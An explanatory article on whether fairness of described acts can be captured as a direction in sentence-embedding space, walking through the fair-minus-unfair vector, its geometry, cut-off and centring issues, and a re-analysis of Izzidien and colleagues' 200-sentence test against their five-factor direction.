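# Fairness as a direction in sentence-embedding space, and why simple vector differences often fail

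## Sentence embeddings, directions and the kind of fairness in question

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, that a language model uses to represent a sentence. The list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and sentences with related meanings tend to lie near one another. Some researchers have proposed that this space contains a fairness direction, along which sentences run from describing unfair acts to describing fair ones. In *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest way to find it, subtracting the embedding of "it was unfair" from the embedding of "it was fair". The resulting direction gave wrong results for many simple sentences. A direction they built from five other pairs of phrases did better.

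### Where embeddings come from

The underlying idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, comes from the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in the 1950s, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Izzidien (2021) explains it with ice and steam in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, which worked on single words and was a forerunner of the 2022 study. "Ice" appears near "solid" more often than near "gas", "steam" does the reverse, and both appear near "water". A program that counts neighbours over a very large body of text, then summarises each word's counts in a few hundred numbers, will give "ice" and "steam" similar but distinct vectors without being told what either word means. However, words with similar neighbours can still differ in meaning. "Fair" and "unfair" both appear near "trial", "price" and "treatment", so their vectors have a great deal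 in common.

Word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, gets its vectors by training a small network to predict words from their neighbours. GloVe, from 2014, fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. Both give each word the same vector in every sentence, which is a serious limitation for judging acts. In Izzidien's example, "killed" has the same vector whether a man killed a taxi driver or the weeds in his garden. Averaging the word vectors of a sentence takes account of what was killed but loses the order of the words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) acknowledged in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that word vectors ignore word order and cannot represent idioms such as "Air Canada", whose meaning is not a combination of "air" and "Canada".

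Sentence encoders produce one embedding for a whole sentence. Cer, Yang and colleagues at Google released two of them with *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), each of which outputs 512 numbers. The more accurate one is a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It recomputes each word's vector using all the other words, then adds up the results. The other needs less computation. It averages the vectors of single words and adjacent word pairs, then passes the average through a further network. This second encoder receives almost the same input for "the boy hit the guard" and "the guard hit the boy". The inputs differ in just one adjacent pair, "boy hit" against "guard hit", and only that pair distinguishes who wronged whom.

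Sentence-BERT is built on BERT, a transformer that Google trained largely to fill in missing words. BERT's raw output makes poor sentence embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how well the closeness of two sentences' embeddings matched human ratings of their similarity, by comparing how each ranked the same sentence pairs. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT outputs scored 54.8, below the 61.3 of averaged GloVe vectors. The average score rose to 74.9 after BERT was trained further on about a million sentence pairs, which people had labelled according to whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. During this training, a classifier has to predict the label from the two embeddings and the absolute difference between them in each dimension, so the training rewards differences that help identify contradictions. That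 makes the encoder promising for subtracting "it was unfair" from "it was fair".

Newer encoders are larger, and the leading ones in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) include OpenAI's Text Embedding v3 Large, which produces 3,072 numbers per text, and Qwen3 Embedding 8B, which accepts a written instruction about what the embedding is for. Developers make many of these encoders by retraining chat-style language models to give similar texts similar embeddings. *Position* (2025), a paper on implied meaning in embeddings, warns that this retraining may not fully preserve the implicit meaning available in the original model. This matters for fairness because sentences imply it more often than they state it.

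A large language model that has not gone through such retraining has no single embedding for a sentence. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new vector for every token at each of its layers, often several dozen. The model uses these vectors, called internal activations, to compute the next layer and, at the end, to predict the next token. Anyone looking for a fairness direction among them therefore has to choose a layer and a token first, and the choice affects the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of traits such as truthfulness and flattery in a 28-layer model, where direction-based methods worked best at the fifteenth layer.

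### Measuring along a direction

Suppose an encoder returns only two numbers per sentence, the direction of interest is d = (3, 4), and one sentence has the embedding s = (4, 3).

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of each vector, by Pythagoras, is 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

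cos(d, s) = (d · s) / (‖d‖ ‖s‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). Dividing the dot product by only the length of d gives the projection of s onto d, here 24 / 5 = 4.8, which is how far along d the point nearest to s lies.

A second sentence at (8, 6) points the same way as the first but is twice as long. Its dot product and projection double, to 48 and 9.6, while its cosine stays at 0.96. A sentence at (4, −3) scores zero on all three measures, and one at (0, −5) has a cosine of −0.8. The three measures always have the same sign, so with a cut-off at zero they all label a sentence fair or unfair in the same way. They can rank two fair sentences differently, unless the encoder gives every embedding the same length.

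Any such score discards a lot of information. A sentence at (8, 0) has exactly the same projection onto d as the one at (4, 3), though the two points are far apart. With 512 numbers instead of two, a sentence's embedding can vary in 511 independent ways without changing its projection. Real cosines also tend to be much smaller than 0.96, since unrelated vectors come out nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a cosine of 0.1 may still carry information.

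### How a difference can stand for a concept

The best-known reason to expect vector subtraction to work is that, with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why. The theory starts with a ratio, which is how often two words occur together divided by how often they would if words fell at random. It describes each word by yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine) and assumes that each attribute multiplies the ratio by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so vectors fitted to the logarithms are also sums, with one contribution from each attribute and a constant. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, so subtracting one from the other cancels everything except royalty's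 contribution, and "queen" minus "woman" leaves the same remainder. In Wikipedia text, the logarithms gave more accurate analogies than the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

How well vector differences work depends on the analogies tested. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe solved 75% of one set of analogies and under 30% of a larger set. The theory covers only words, and attributes that act independently of each other. Fairness is less likely to fit it, because the fairness of an act often depends on a combination of words. For example, neither "killed" nor "weeds" alone is enough to judge whether killing weeds is fair.

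Directions became famous through work on gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted "he" from "she" in a word2vec embedding of Google News and projected the names of occupations onto the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end, "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other, and the projections correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was. Because a word like "man" can also mean humankind, or serve as a verb or an exclamation, they used ten pairs, from "she" and "he" to "Mary" and "John", and computed the first principal component of the differences, the line along which the ten vary most. This component accounted for most of the variation. They then removed it from words that ought to be neutral, hoping to remove the bias too. Gonen and Goldberg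 (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, applied the removal to the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias, then used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups without any labels. The groups still matched gender for 92.5% of the words. The direction measured gender association well, but removing it left most of the association in place. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites later work that found gender information across hundreds of directions.

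### Fair acts and pleasant words

Fairness here is a property of acts, meaning whether one party treats another fairly. Izzidien and colleagues aim to capture what people typically perceive as fair, and say they are not addressing any specific type, such as fairness in how goods are shared out. In the 2021 paper, Izzidien describes fair acts as those that people would accept having done to them. This is at best a first approximation, since a guilty defendant might well object to a just verdict. The fairness of acts is a separate subject from the fairness of algorithms, which computer scientists define by statistical properties of automated decisions, such as whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

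Valence is easy to confuse with moral valence. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant, good or bad, a text sounds overall. Moral valence is whether the act it describes is morally good or bad. The two differ in an example from Izzidien and colleagues, "The court convicted the criminal". Most readers would call the act fair, yet "convicted" and "criminal" are both unpleasant words.

Such sentences are exceptions, which is a problem for the method. People mostly describe kind acts in kind words, so pleasantness and moral valence are correlated in ordinary text. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), analogies by vector addition follow when the attributes behind the co-occurrence counts are only weakly correlated. Royalty and gender plausibly meet that condition, but fairness and pleasantness almost certainly do not. "It was fair" differs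 from "it was unfair" in both, so subtracting one embedding from the other does not cancel the pleasantness.

### Three questions in one

"Can fairness be represented as a direction?" combines at least three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether any direction separates fair sentences from unfair ones. Such a direction is easy to find. If an encoder returns 512 numbers, some direction and cut-off will perfectly split almost any 200 sentences, even if a coin toss decided which to label fair. The direction is only interesting if it also separates sentences not used to find it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind has no definite content until it specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact feature and the set of texts. Their example is a network trained on moves from games of Othello. Probes, simple classifiers trained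 on a model's internal activations, could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead used probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. Changing the definition of fairness could similarly change how well a direction separates the sentences.

The difference "fair" minus "unfair" need not be the direction that separates fair acts from unfair ones, even when a perfect separating direction exists. Imagine an encoder that outputs two numbers. The first tracks moral valence, 1 for every fair act and −1 for every unfair one, and the second tracks how pleasant the wording is. The direction (1, 0) then sorts every sentence correctly. But suppose "it was fair" sits at (1, 3) and "it was unfair" at (−1, −3). Their difference is (2, 6), which mostly reflects pleasantness. If "The court convicted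 the criminal" sits at (1, −1), its dot product with that difference is 2 − 6 = −4, so the method classifies a fair act as unfair. The error comes from the two anchor sentences used to define the direction, and a direction fitted to many moral verbs or to labelled examples might avoid it.

Information can be easy to read from a model's activations even if the model's output does not depend on it. The usual way to test whether a model uses a direction is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes picked out directions that predicted a concept well but had little effect on later computation. Probes confined to directions with a large downstream effect detected the concept nearly as well and steered the model much better.

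Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to unify such questions in one theory. In Lee and colleagues' summary, they ask whether all contrasting pairs for a concept share one subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it, and they show that the three coincide under a suitable inner product (a generalised dot product). The proof covers only a model's last layer and concepts that come in word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". There is no such guarantee for fairness in whole sentences, so each question needs its own evidence. Whether the model uses the direction is hardly a question for a finished sentence embedding, because the embedding is the encoder's final output and the encoder computes nothing further from it. The question does matter for the internal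 activations of large language models, where any later layer might use the direction or ignore it.

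## How a fair-minus-unfair direction is built and used to score a sentence

Building the direction takes two anchor sentences and one subtraction. Izzidien and colleagues chose "it was fair" and "it was unfair", which differ in a single word, and embedded both with the Universal Sentence Encoder. If f is the embedding of the fair anchor and u that of the unfair one, the difference vector is

d = f − u

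A new sentence with embedding s gets the score d · s, or the cosine similarity between d and s. The method labels the sentence fair if the score is above zero and unfair if it is below zero. The method needs no labelled examples or further training. The researchers included this direction mainly as a comparison for the one they built from five pairs of phrases. They expected it to give conflicting results, because people use the word "fair" in different ways.

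Developers use much the same method for other concepts. OpenAI's guide *Vector embeddings* includes code that classifies Amazon food reviews as positive or negative. The code embeds the labels "positive" and "negative", then scores each review by its cosine similarity with "positive" minus its cosine similarity with "negative". A score above zero counts as positive. Before scoring, the code removes lukewarm three-star reviews. The fairness method has no such filter, so it also labels sentences that have nothing to do with fairness, such as "the man opened the window".

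Subtracting the unfair anchor u from the fair anchor f assumes that the two sentences differ only in fairness. Suppose f = c + g and u = c − g, where c is everything the sentences have in common (the past tense, the vague "it", the fact that someone is passing judgement) and g is fairness. Then f − u = 2g, which leaves only fairness. *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021), a preprint of the 2022 study, describes adding and subtracting vectors as a way to narrow a vector's associations, and compares it to finding the overlap in a Venn diagram.

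In practice the anchors also differ in pleasantness, and the encoder might represent "it was" slightly differently in the two sentences. Call all of this r. The difference vector is then 2g + r, and the score becomes

d · s = 2(g · s) + r · s

With the imaginary two-number encoder described earlier, the second term outweighed the first for "The court convicted the criminal".

### What the sign of the score depends on

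Most current encoders return embeddings of length 1, including 28 of the 29 that Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) checked in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. TensorFlow's guide to the Universal Sentence Encoder describes the encoder's embeddings as "approximately normalized", meaning close to length 1, so the algebra below also roughly applies to the 2022 study.

When f, u and s all have length 1, a dot product between any two of them is also their cosine similarity. Expanding the score gives

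d · s = f · s − u · s = cos(f, s) − cos(u, s)

which is the calculation in OpenAI's code. It also has a simple geometric meaning. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, an identity that Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, uses to show that cosine and ordinary distance rank neighbours identically. Substituting it into the score gives

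d · s = ½ (‖s − u‖² − ‖s − f‖²)

The score is therefore positive exactly when the sentence lies nearer to "it was fair" than to "it was unfair", even if it is far from both. A sentence about the weather, for example, could count as fair only because it is very slightly nearer to "it was fair".

The earlier *Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison explicitly by embedding questions such as "Should I kill?" and checking whether each was closer to "Yes, I should" or "No, I should not".

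For a test sentence of length 1, the cosine with d is just the dot product divided by the length of d:

‖d‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(f, u))

This length limits how large a dot product can be. If the anchors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, d has a length of about 0.45, and every sentence scores between −0.45 and 0.45. A small dot product may only mean that the anchors are very similar, so dot products are harder to compare between encoders than cosines.

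### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Imagine an encoder that returns three numbers per sentence: content shared by all sentences, good versus bad, and language of blame. It places the fair anchor at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the unfair anchor at (0.6, 0, 0.8), both of length 1. The difference vector is

d = (0.8, 0.6, 0) − (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.6, −0.8)

Three test sentences, also of length 1, then score as follows.

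| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with fair anchor | Cosine with unfair anchor | Score (dot product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man excused the visitor | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.768 | 0.872 | −0.104 |
| The father murdered the boy | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.280 | 0.480 | −0.200 |
| The teenager slandered the attendant | (0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | 0.192 | 0.872 | −0.680 |

The sentence about excusing a visitor is scored as unfair. Its position on the good side of the second axis adds 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 to the score, but "excused" also carries language of blame, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. Murder and slander are both correctly labeled unfair, but slander scores more than three times as negative, even though murder is the worse act on the second axis (−0.6 against −0.48). This happens because the encoder detects plenty of blame language in the slander sentence and none in a plain report of a killing.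 The second axis alone would have ranked all three sentences sensibly.

The subtraction also doesn't fully cancel the shared content, leaving 0.2 on the first axis. Both anchors must have length 1, and the unfair anchor has more distinctive content than the fair one (0.8 against 0.6), so it has less length left for what they share. As a result, every sentence here gets a small bonus of 0.12 to 0.16 towards "fair" just for containing ordinary content.

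Real embeddings produced similar errors. In the test by Izzidien and colleagues, "the man excused the visitor" had the lowest score of the fair sentences, and the slander sentence scored far lower than the murder sentence. They guess that "excused" scored low because it mostly appears in text about wrongdoing, since fair acts seldom need excusing.

### Why zero may be the wrong cut-off

A cut-off at zero makes sense if sentences that have nothing to do with fairness score about zero. Embeddings cluster on one side of the origin (the point where every number is zero) rather than spreading evenly around it, so the average score of these sentences may not be close to zero.

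*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be zero if vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. A high raw cosine therefore doesn't show that two words are especially similar. If random pairs average 0.99, two words with a similarity of 0.95 are unusually different, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from each measurement.

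The internal vectors of a newer model, Google's Gemma 2, show a similar pattern. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the average vector across all vocabulary items grows in length from 25 to 424 across the layers. In the deeper layers, a typical item's distance from that average is only 0.6 to 0.7 times the average's length.

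Sentence encoders vary widely in how evenly they spread their embeddings. Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 encoders. The length of the average, which would be near zero if the embeddings were evenly spread, ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. Squaring this length gives the average cosine between two random sentences, which is about 0.04 in the most even encoder and 0.74 in the least even. The sample over-represents uneven encoders because the researchers added more of them after noticing that these gained most from correction. Still, the results show that training an encoder to compare sentences does not reliably stop its embeddings from crowding together.

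Let μ be the average embedding. The average score is then d · μ, and unless d happens to be perpendicular to μ, it is not zero. The simplest correction is to subtract μ from each test sentence before scoring it:

corrected score = d · (s − μ) = d · s − d · μ

Subtracting μ from the sentence embeddings is called centring. It gives the same labels as leaving the embeddings alone and moving the cut-off from zero to d · μ. Subtracting μ from the anchors as well doesn't change the direction, because (f − μ) − (u − μ) = f − u.

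In the invented example, the average sentence in a collection of neutral news reports might be at (0.7, 0, 0). It scores 0.14, so without a correction a typical neutral report, such as one about a train arriving on time, would count as fair. The average in a collection of complaint letters might be at (0.7, −0.1, 0.3), which scores −0.16. The three test sentences get different scores depending on which average the builder subtracts.

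| Sentence | Raw score | News average subtracted | Complaints average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man excused the visitor | −0.104 | −0.244 | +0.056 |
| The father murdered the boy | −0.200 | −0.340 | −0.040 |
| The teenager slandered the attendant | −0.680 | −0.820 | −0.520 |

Centring on the complaint letters happens to label all three sentences correctly. Centring on the average of the three sentences themselves would mean subtracting −0.328, which would give murder a score of +0.128 and label it fair. Centring puts the cut-off at the average of some collection of text, which is the boundary between fair and unfair only if the collection is balanced between the two. It also moves every score by the same amount, so no choice of average puts murder below slander.

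Ren and colleagues compared subtraction with a second correction, which removes each embedding's component along μ. With the news average, this is equivalent to deleting the first axis, so the direction becomes (0, 0.6, −0.8) and ordinary content no longer raises the score. The sentence about excusing a visitor still scores −0.224 because the correction doesn't remove the language of blame.

On a large benchmark of embedding tasks, this second correction clearly improved classification in 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly worsened it in none. The gains were small. In five encoders studied more closely, the average score changed by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Whitening, a stronger treatment that rescales the embeddings until they vary equally in every direction, lowered the score in all five, by up to 5.18 points, which suggests that some of the unevenness it removes is useful.

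Centring probably helps a fairness score more than these small gains suggest. Classification tasks on such benchmarks usually fit a classifier to labelled examples, which adjusts the cut-off to where the embeddings lie. A fair-minus-unfair direction with a cut-off fixed at zero cannot adjust, so an offset in the embeddings harms it more.

With even a few dozen labelled sentences, a builder can put the cut-off where it best separates fair from unfair, then check it on other labelled sentences. This gives up the method's main advantage, that it needs no labels, but it takes far fewer labels than fitting a new direction. Another option is to leave sentences near the cut-off unclassified.

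### Cosine or dot product

The choice of measure matters more when embeddings differ in length, or when a few of their dimensions dominate the rest.

The best-known warning about cosine similarity comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first number in every item's vector and dividing the first number in every user's vector by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Under one form of training, both versions score equally well, so the cosine is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme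 case, every item has a cosine of zero with every other item.

Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks. Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training. If a model must keep its vectors at length 1 during training, it cannot stretch them freely and the ambiguity disappears. Rescaling them to length 1 afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles. This is reassuring about encoders trained by comparing cosines, as most recent ones are, but less so about the original Sentence-BERT recipe, which trained a classifier on embeddings of any length.

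Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. In ten encoders, the variation between sentences was well spread across dimensions, and the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with human labels. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055. That alternative typically compared the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings, which prevents a few huge values from dominating. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost.

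An encoder's training doesn't reliably show whether its embeddings will be uneven or well spread. E5-Mistral was trained by comparing cosines and is still uneven, while multilingual BERT had no such training and is well spread. Parupudi tests for unevenness by finding the dimension that varies most and checking whether it accounts for more than 1% of the total variance.

The direction d is the fair anchor's embedding minus the unfair anchor's. Subtraction removes any offset that all embeddings share, but not a dimension that varies widely from sentence to sentence. If the two anchors happen to differ in such a dimension, it can dominate the score with either cosine or the dot product. For an encoder whose embeddings are well spread and have length 1, the dot product is simpler and just as good. Cosine is the safer default for other encoders because it stops longer embeddings from getting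 more extreme scores. OpenAI lets builders shorten its embeddings by cutting off the later numbers, but they have to rescale the result to length 1 before using the dot product in place of cosine.

### Choosing the anchors and the encoder

If two anchors differ in only one word, subtraction is most likely to cancel everything else, but the direction then depends heavily on that word, including its other uses. Longer anchors can make the intended meaning clearer. For another of their directions, Izzidien and colleagues subtracted "was sent to prison and punished" from "was free to and rewarded". They used two contrasts because "free" can also mean "at no charge". However, these anchors differ in several ways, including whether they mention prison.

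The length of the difference vector also depends on how the opposite is worded. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, Izzidien and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.55 between "responsible" and "irresponsible", and 0.71 between "responsible" and "not responsible". By the formula for ‖d‖, the differences would have lengths of about 0.95 and 0.76. Some of the extra length with "irresponsible" may come from disapproval, which "not responsible" expresses less strongly, so a longer difference vector does not necessarily isolate the intended concept better.

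Using several wordings makes the score depend less on any one of them. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" could produce different answers about the same act, so they averaged the scores from ten pairs of question and answer. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the phrases share. Izzidien and colleagues suggest that an automated search of the encoder's training text, rather than a person, should ideally choose the wording.

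Izzidien and colleagues chose the Universal Sentence Encoder partly because earlier work on moral scores had used it, and partly as a compromise between accuracy and the computing power required. They added Sentence-BERT because it takes more account of context. Someone starting a new project could favor an encoder whose average embedding is short, since zero is then closer to the average score. That should not be the only criterion, because *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that how evenly embeddings should be spread depends on the task. TensorFlow's guide warns that longer texts have more "diluted" embeddings, so a single unfair act in a long paragraph may barely affect the score.

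The anchors and the test sentences need to be embedded in exactly the same way, whichever encoder the builder picks. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two common ways of getting one embedding per sentence from BERT-family models: averaging the vectors of all the tokens, or taking the vector of a special marker at the start. In two of the four models, the two embeddings of the same sentence were almost perpendicular, yet classifiers did about equally well with either one on a wide range of language tasks. A direction built from one kind of embedding would therefore be close to meaningless for the other. A low cosine between two embeddings is also weak evidence that either one is missing information.

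Some encoders accept a written instruction, which can also shift their embeddings. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to classify the text turned one encoder's average embedding by about 30 degrees, while an instruction to retrieve search results turned it by only 8. A builder who uses an instruction should therefore put the same one before the anchors, the test sentences and the sentences used to compute the average.

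## The test on 200 sentences and what its numbers show

Izzidien and colleagues tested the fair-minus-unfair direction on 200 short sentences, each about one party doing something to another. Half were fair, such as "the shopkeeper assisted the customer", and half were unfair, such as "the prisoner murdered the inmate". Three men in professional jobs, aged 24 to 44, compiled the list. Two women and another man then marked every sentence as fair or unfair, with no further instructions, and all their marks matched the original labels. Because they agreed completely, doubtful labels cannot explain the direction's mistakes, but the list also has no hard cases. Even a perfect result would therefore be weak evidence of how the direction handles acts that people argue over.

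*Measuring a Texts Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (2021), another preprint of the study, contains an earlier version of the test but not the volunteers' check. Its hundred unfair sentences include "The university housed the students". All three volunteers are unlikely to have called that unfair, so the researchers probably corrected the list before the check.

### Results for fair minus unfair

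The researchers embedded the sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder and began with 36 of them, 18 fair and 18 unfair, as an illustration. The fairness direction put 14 of the 36 on the wrong side of zero (13 in the preprint). It also gave a sentence about misinforming someone a score of −0.087 and one about murder −0.024, which makes misinforming more than three times as unfair as murder. The journal article describes the 36 as a random selection from the 200, but in the preprint only five of them appear word for word in the full list, so they are better treated as a second, smaller set of similar sentences.

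On the full list, the direction gave these labels.

| | Labelled fair | Labelled unfair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fair sentences | 45 | 55 |
| 100 unfair sentences | 18 | 82 |

Four standard measures follow from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all sentences labelled correctly. Precision is the share of sentences labelled fair that are fair, and recall is the share of fair sentences that are labelled fair. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

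accuracy = (45 + 82) / 200 = 63.5%

precision = 45 / (45 + 18) = 71.4%

recall = 45 / (45 + 55) = 45%

F1 = 2 × 71.4 × 45 / (71.4 + 45) = 55.2

Izzidien and colleagues swap precision and recall, printing precision as 45.0 and recall as 71.4. With the figures corrected, the direction misses more than half of the fair acts, but it is usually right when it labels a sentence fair. The printed figures would mean that it finds most fair acts but also labels many unfair ones as fair. The swap does not change F1.

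The direction's F1 of 55.2 is lower than the 66.7 that would come from calling every sentence fair (precision 50%, recall 100%). But this F1 does not count the 82 unfair sentences that the direction labelled correctly, so it penalises methods that label few sentences fair. If F1 is instead calculated for finding unfair sentences, the same 200 labels give 69.2. Accuracy counts both kinds of sentence equally, and calling every sentence fair would give an accuracy of only 50%.

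The direction carries some information about fairness. Of the 63 sentences it labelled fair, 45 were fair, compared with about 31 or 32 expected from a random selection. If the sentences are independent, an excess that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. Still, 63.5% accuracy is poor for sentences that every volunteer labelled correctly.

### How much a better cut-off would help

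The direction classified 137 of the 200 sentences as unfair, although only 100 were, and 55 of its 73 errors were fair acts that scored below zero. A cut-off at zero produces this pattern when it is too high for the encoder's embeddings, a problem that centring is meant to correct. Izzidien and colleagues do not report trying another cut-off.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how well the best cut-off would have done, assuming that the scores of fair and unfair sentences each form a bell curve with the same spread. Since 45% of fair sentences and 18% of unfair sentences score above zero, zero must lie about 0.13 standard deviations above the fair average and 0.92 above the unfair average. The two averages are then only 0.79 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off, halfway between them, would label about 65% of each group correctly.

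Moving the cut-off would raise F1 from about 55 to 65, but accuracy by only about two points. The misplaced cut-off explains much of the low F1, while the low accuracy comes mainly from the overlap between the two groups of scores, which no cut-off can remove. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are only a guide.

### A direction built from five factors

Izzidien and colleagues instead proposed a direction based on the factors that lead people to treat others fairly. They found these factors in psychology experiments and wrote a pair of anchor phrases for each, without using the words "fair" or "unfair".

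Much of the researchers' evidence comes from the dictator game. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to someone else, who has no say and cannot retaliate, so fear of punishment is not a motive for sharing. The researchers start from Engel's meta-analysis of 25 years of these games. Apart from the player's age, the factors that most increased giving in two-person games were the recipient's need and the legitimacy of their claim.

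Izzidien and colleagues argue that both factors come down to responsibility. A person in need relies on the giver, and a person who has earned a share has a right to it, so someone else has a duty to provide it. Other experiments in their review support this view. In one, selfish choices almost vanished when players read a note that the recipient "relies on you". In another, by Cryder and Loewenstein, the chances of giving roughly tripled when one person was solely responsible for the recipient's outcome. Players who could delegate the decision to an agent usually did, and recipients then got much less.

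The review adds three factors that affect how people see their responsibility: benefit or harm to the recipient, benefit or harm to the wider public, and the joy or pain involved. The last factor, reward and punishment, comes from research outside the dictator game, which allows no punishment.

| Factor | Added phrase | Subtracted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
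| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |
| Consequence | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |

Most of these experiments measure how much people give away rather than how an onlooker judges an act. They also don't show that sentences about fair acts will lie near phrases about responsibility or joy in an encoder's space. Izzidien and colleagues hypothesize that they will, based on the idea that language reflects its speakers' values, so the main evidence for the five pairs has to come from the sentence test.

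Each pair gives a difference vector, and the five-factor vector is their sum:

v = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅

The dot product of v with a sentence s is then the sum of five separate scores:

v · s = v₁ · s + v₂ · s + v₃ · s + v₄ · s + v₅ · s

The formula does not rescale the five difference vectors to a common length, so longer vectors count for more. The two consequence phrases differ in nearly every word, so their difference vector is probably among the longest. If so, consequence outweighs responsibility in the total, although responsibility comes first in the psychological account.

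Some of the pairs did badly when used alone on the 36 illustrative sentences. The responsibility pair labelled 11 of the 18 unfair acts as responsible. The consequence pair made the opposite mistake and placed most of the fair acts on the side of prison and punishment. Such errors partly cancel when the pairs are added together.

The five-factor vector labelled 163 of the 200 sentences correctly, 73 fair and 90 unfair. That was 36 more than fair minus unfair got right. The five-factor vector's accuracy was 81.5%, its precision 88.0%, its recall 73% and its F1 79.8. The preprint gives an F1 of 81.0, but the columns for unfair sentences in its tables add up to 90 instead of 100, so the journal's figure of 79.8 is safer to use.

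Part of this gain could have come from zero happening to be a better cut-off for the five-factor vector, since errors in opposite directions pull the average score back towards the middle. The bell-curve estimate suggests that this explains only a small part of the gain. With the best cut-off for each, the five-factor vector would reach about 83% accuracy and the fair-minus-unfair vector about 65%.

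The psychology may not explain the new direction's better result. The new direction uses five pairs and the old one uses only one, and using several pairs reduces the influence of any one word's quirks. A direction built from five wordings of fairness itself, such as "it was just" minus "it was unjust", would have been a closer comparison, but the researchers did not include one. All five of their pairs also contrast something pleasant with something unpleasant, which may be enough to sort a list like this one.

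### The missing result for Sentence-BERT

Izzidien and colleagues repeated the five-factor test with Sentence-BERT and correctly classified 95 fair and 99 unfair sentences. In their table, the share of unfair sentences labelled fair is 91%, evidently a misprint for 1%, because the column must add up to 100%.

| Direction and encoder | Fair sentences right | Unfair sentences right | Accuracy | F1 |
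|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair minus unfair, Universal Sentence Encoder | 45 | 82 | 63.5% | 55.2 |
| Five-factor, Universal Sentence Encoder | 73 | 90 | 81.5% | 79.8 |
| Five-factor, Sentence-BERT | 95 | 99 | 97.0% | 96.9 |
| Fair minus unfair, Sentence-BERT | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

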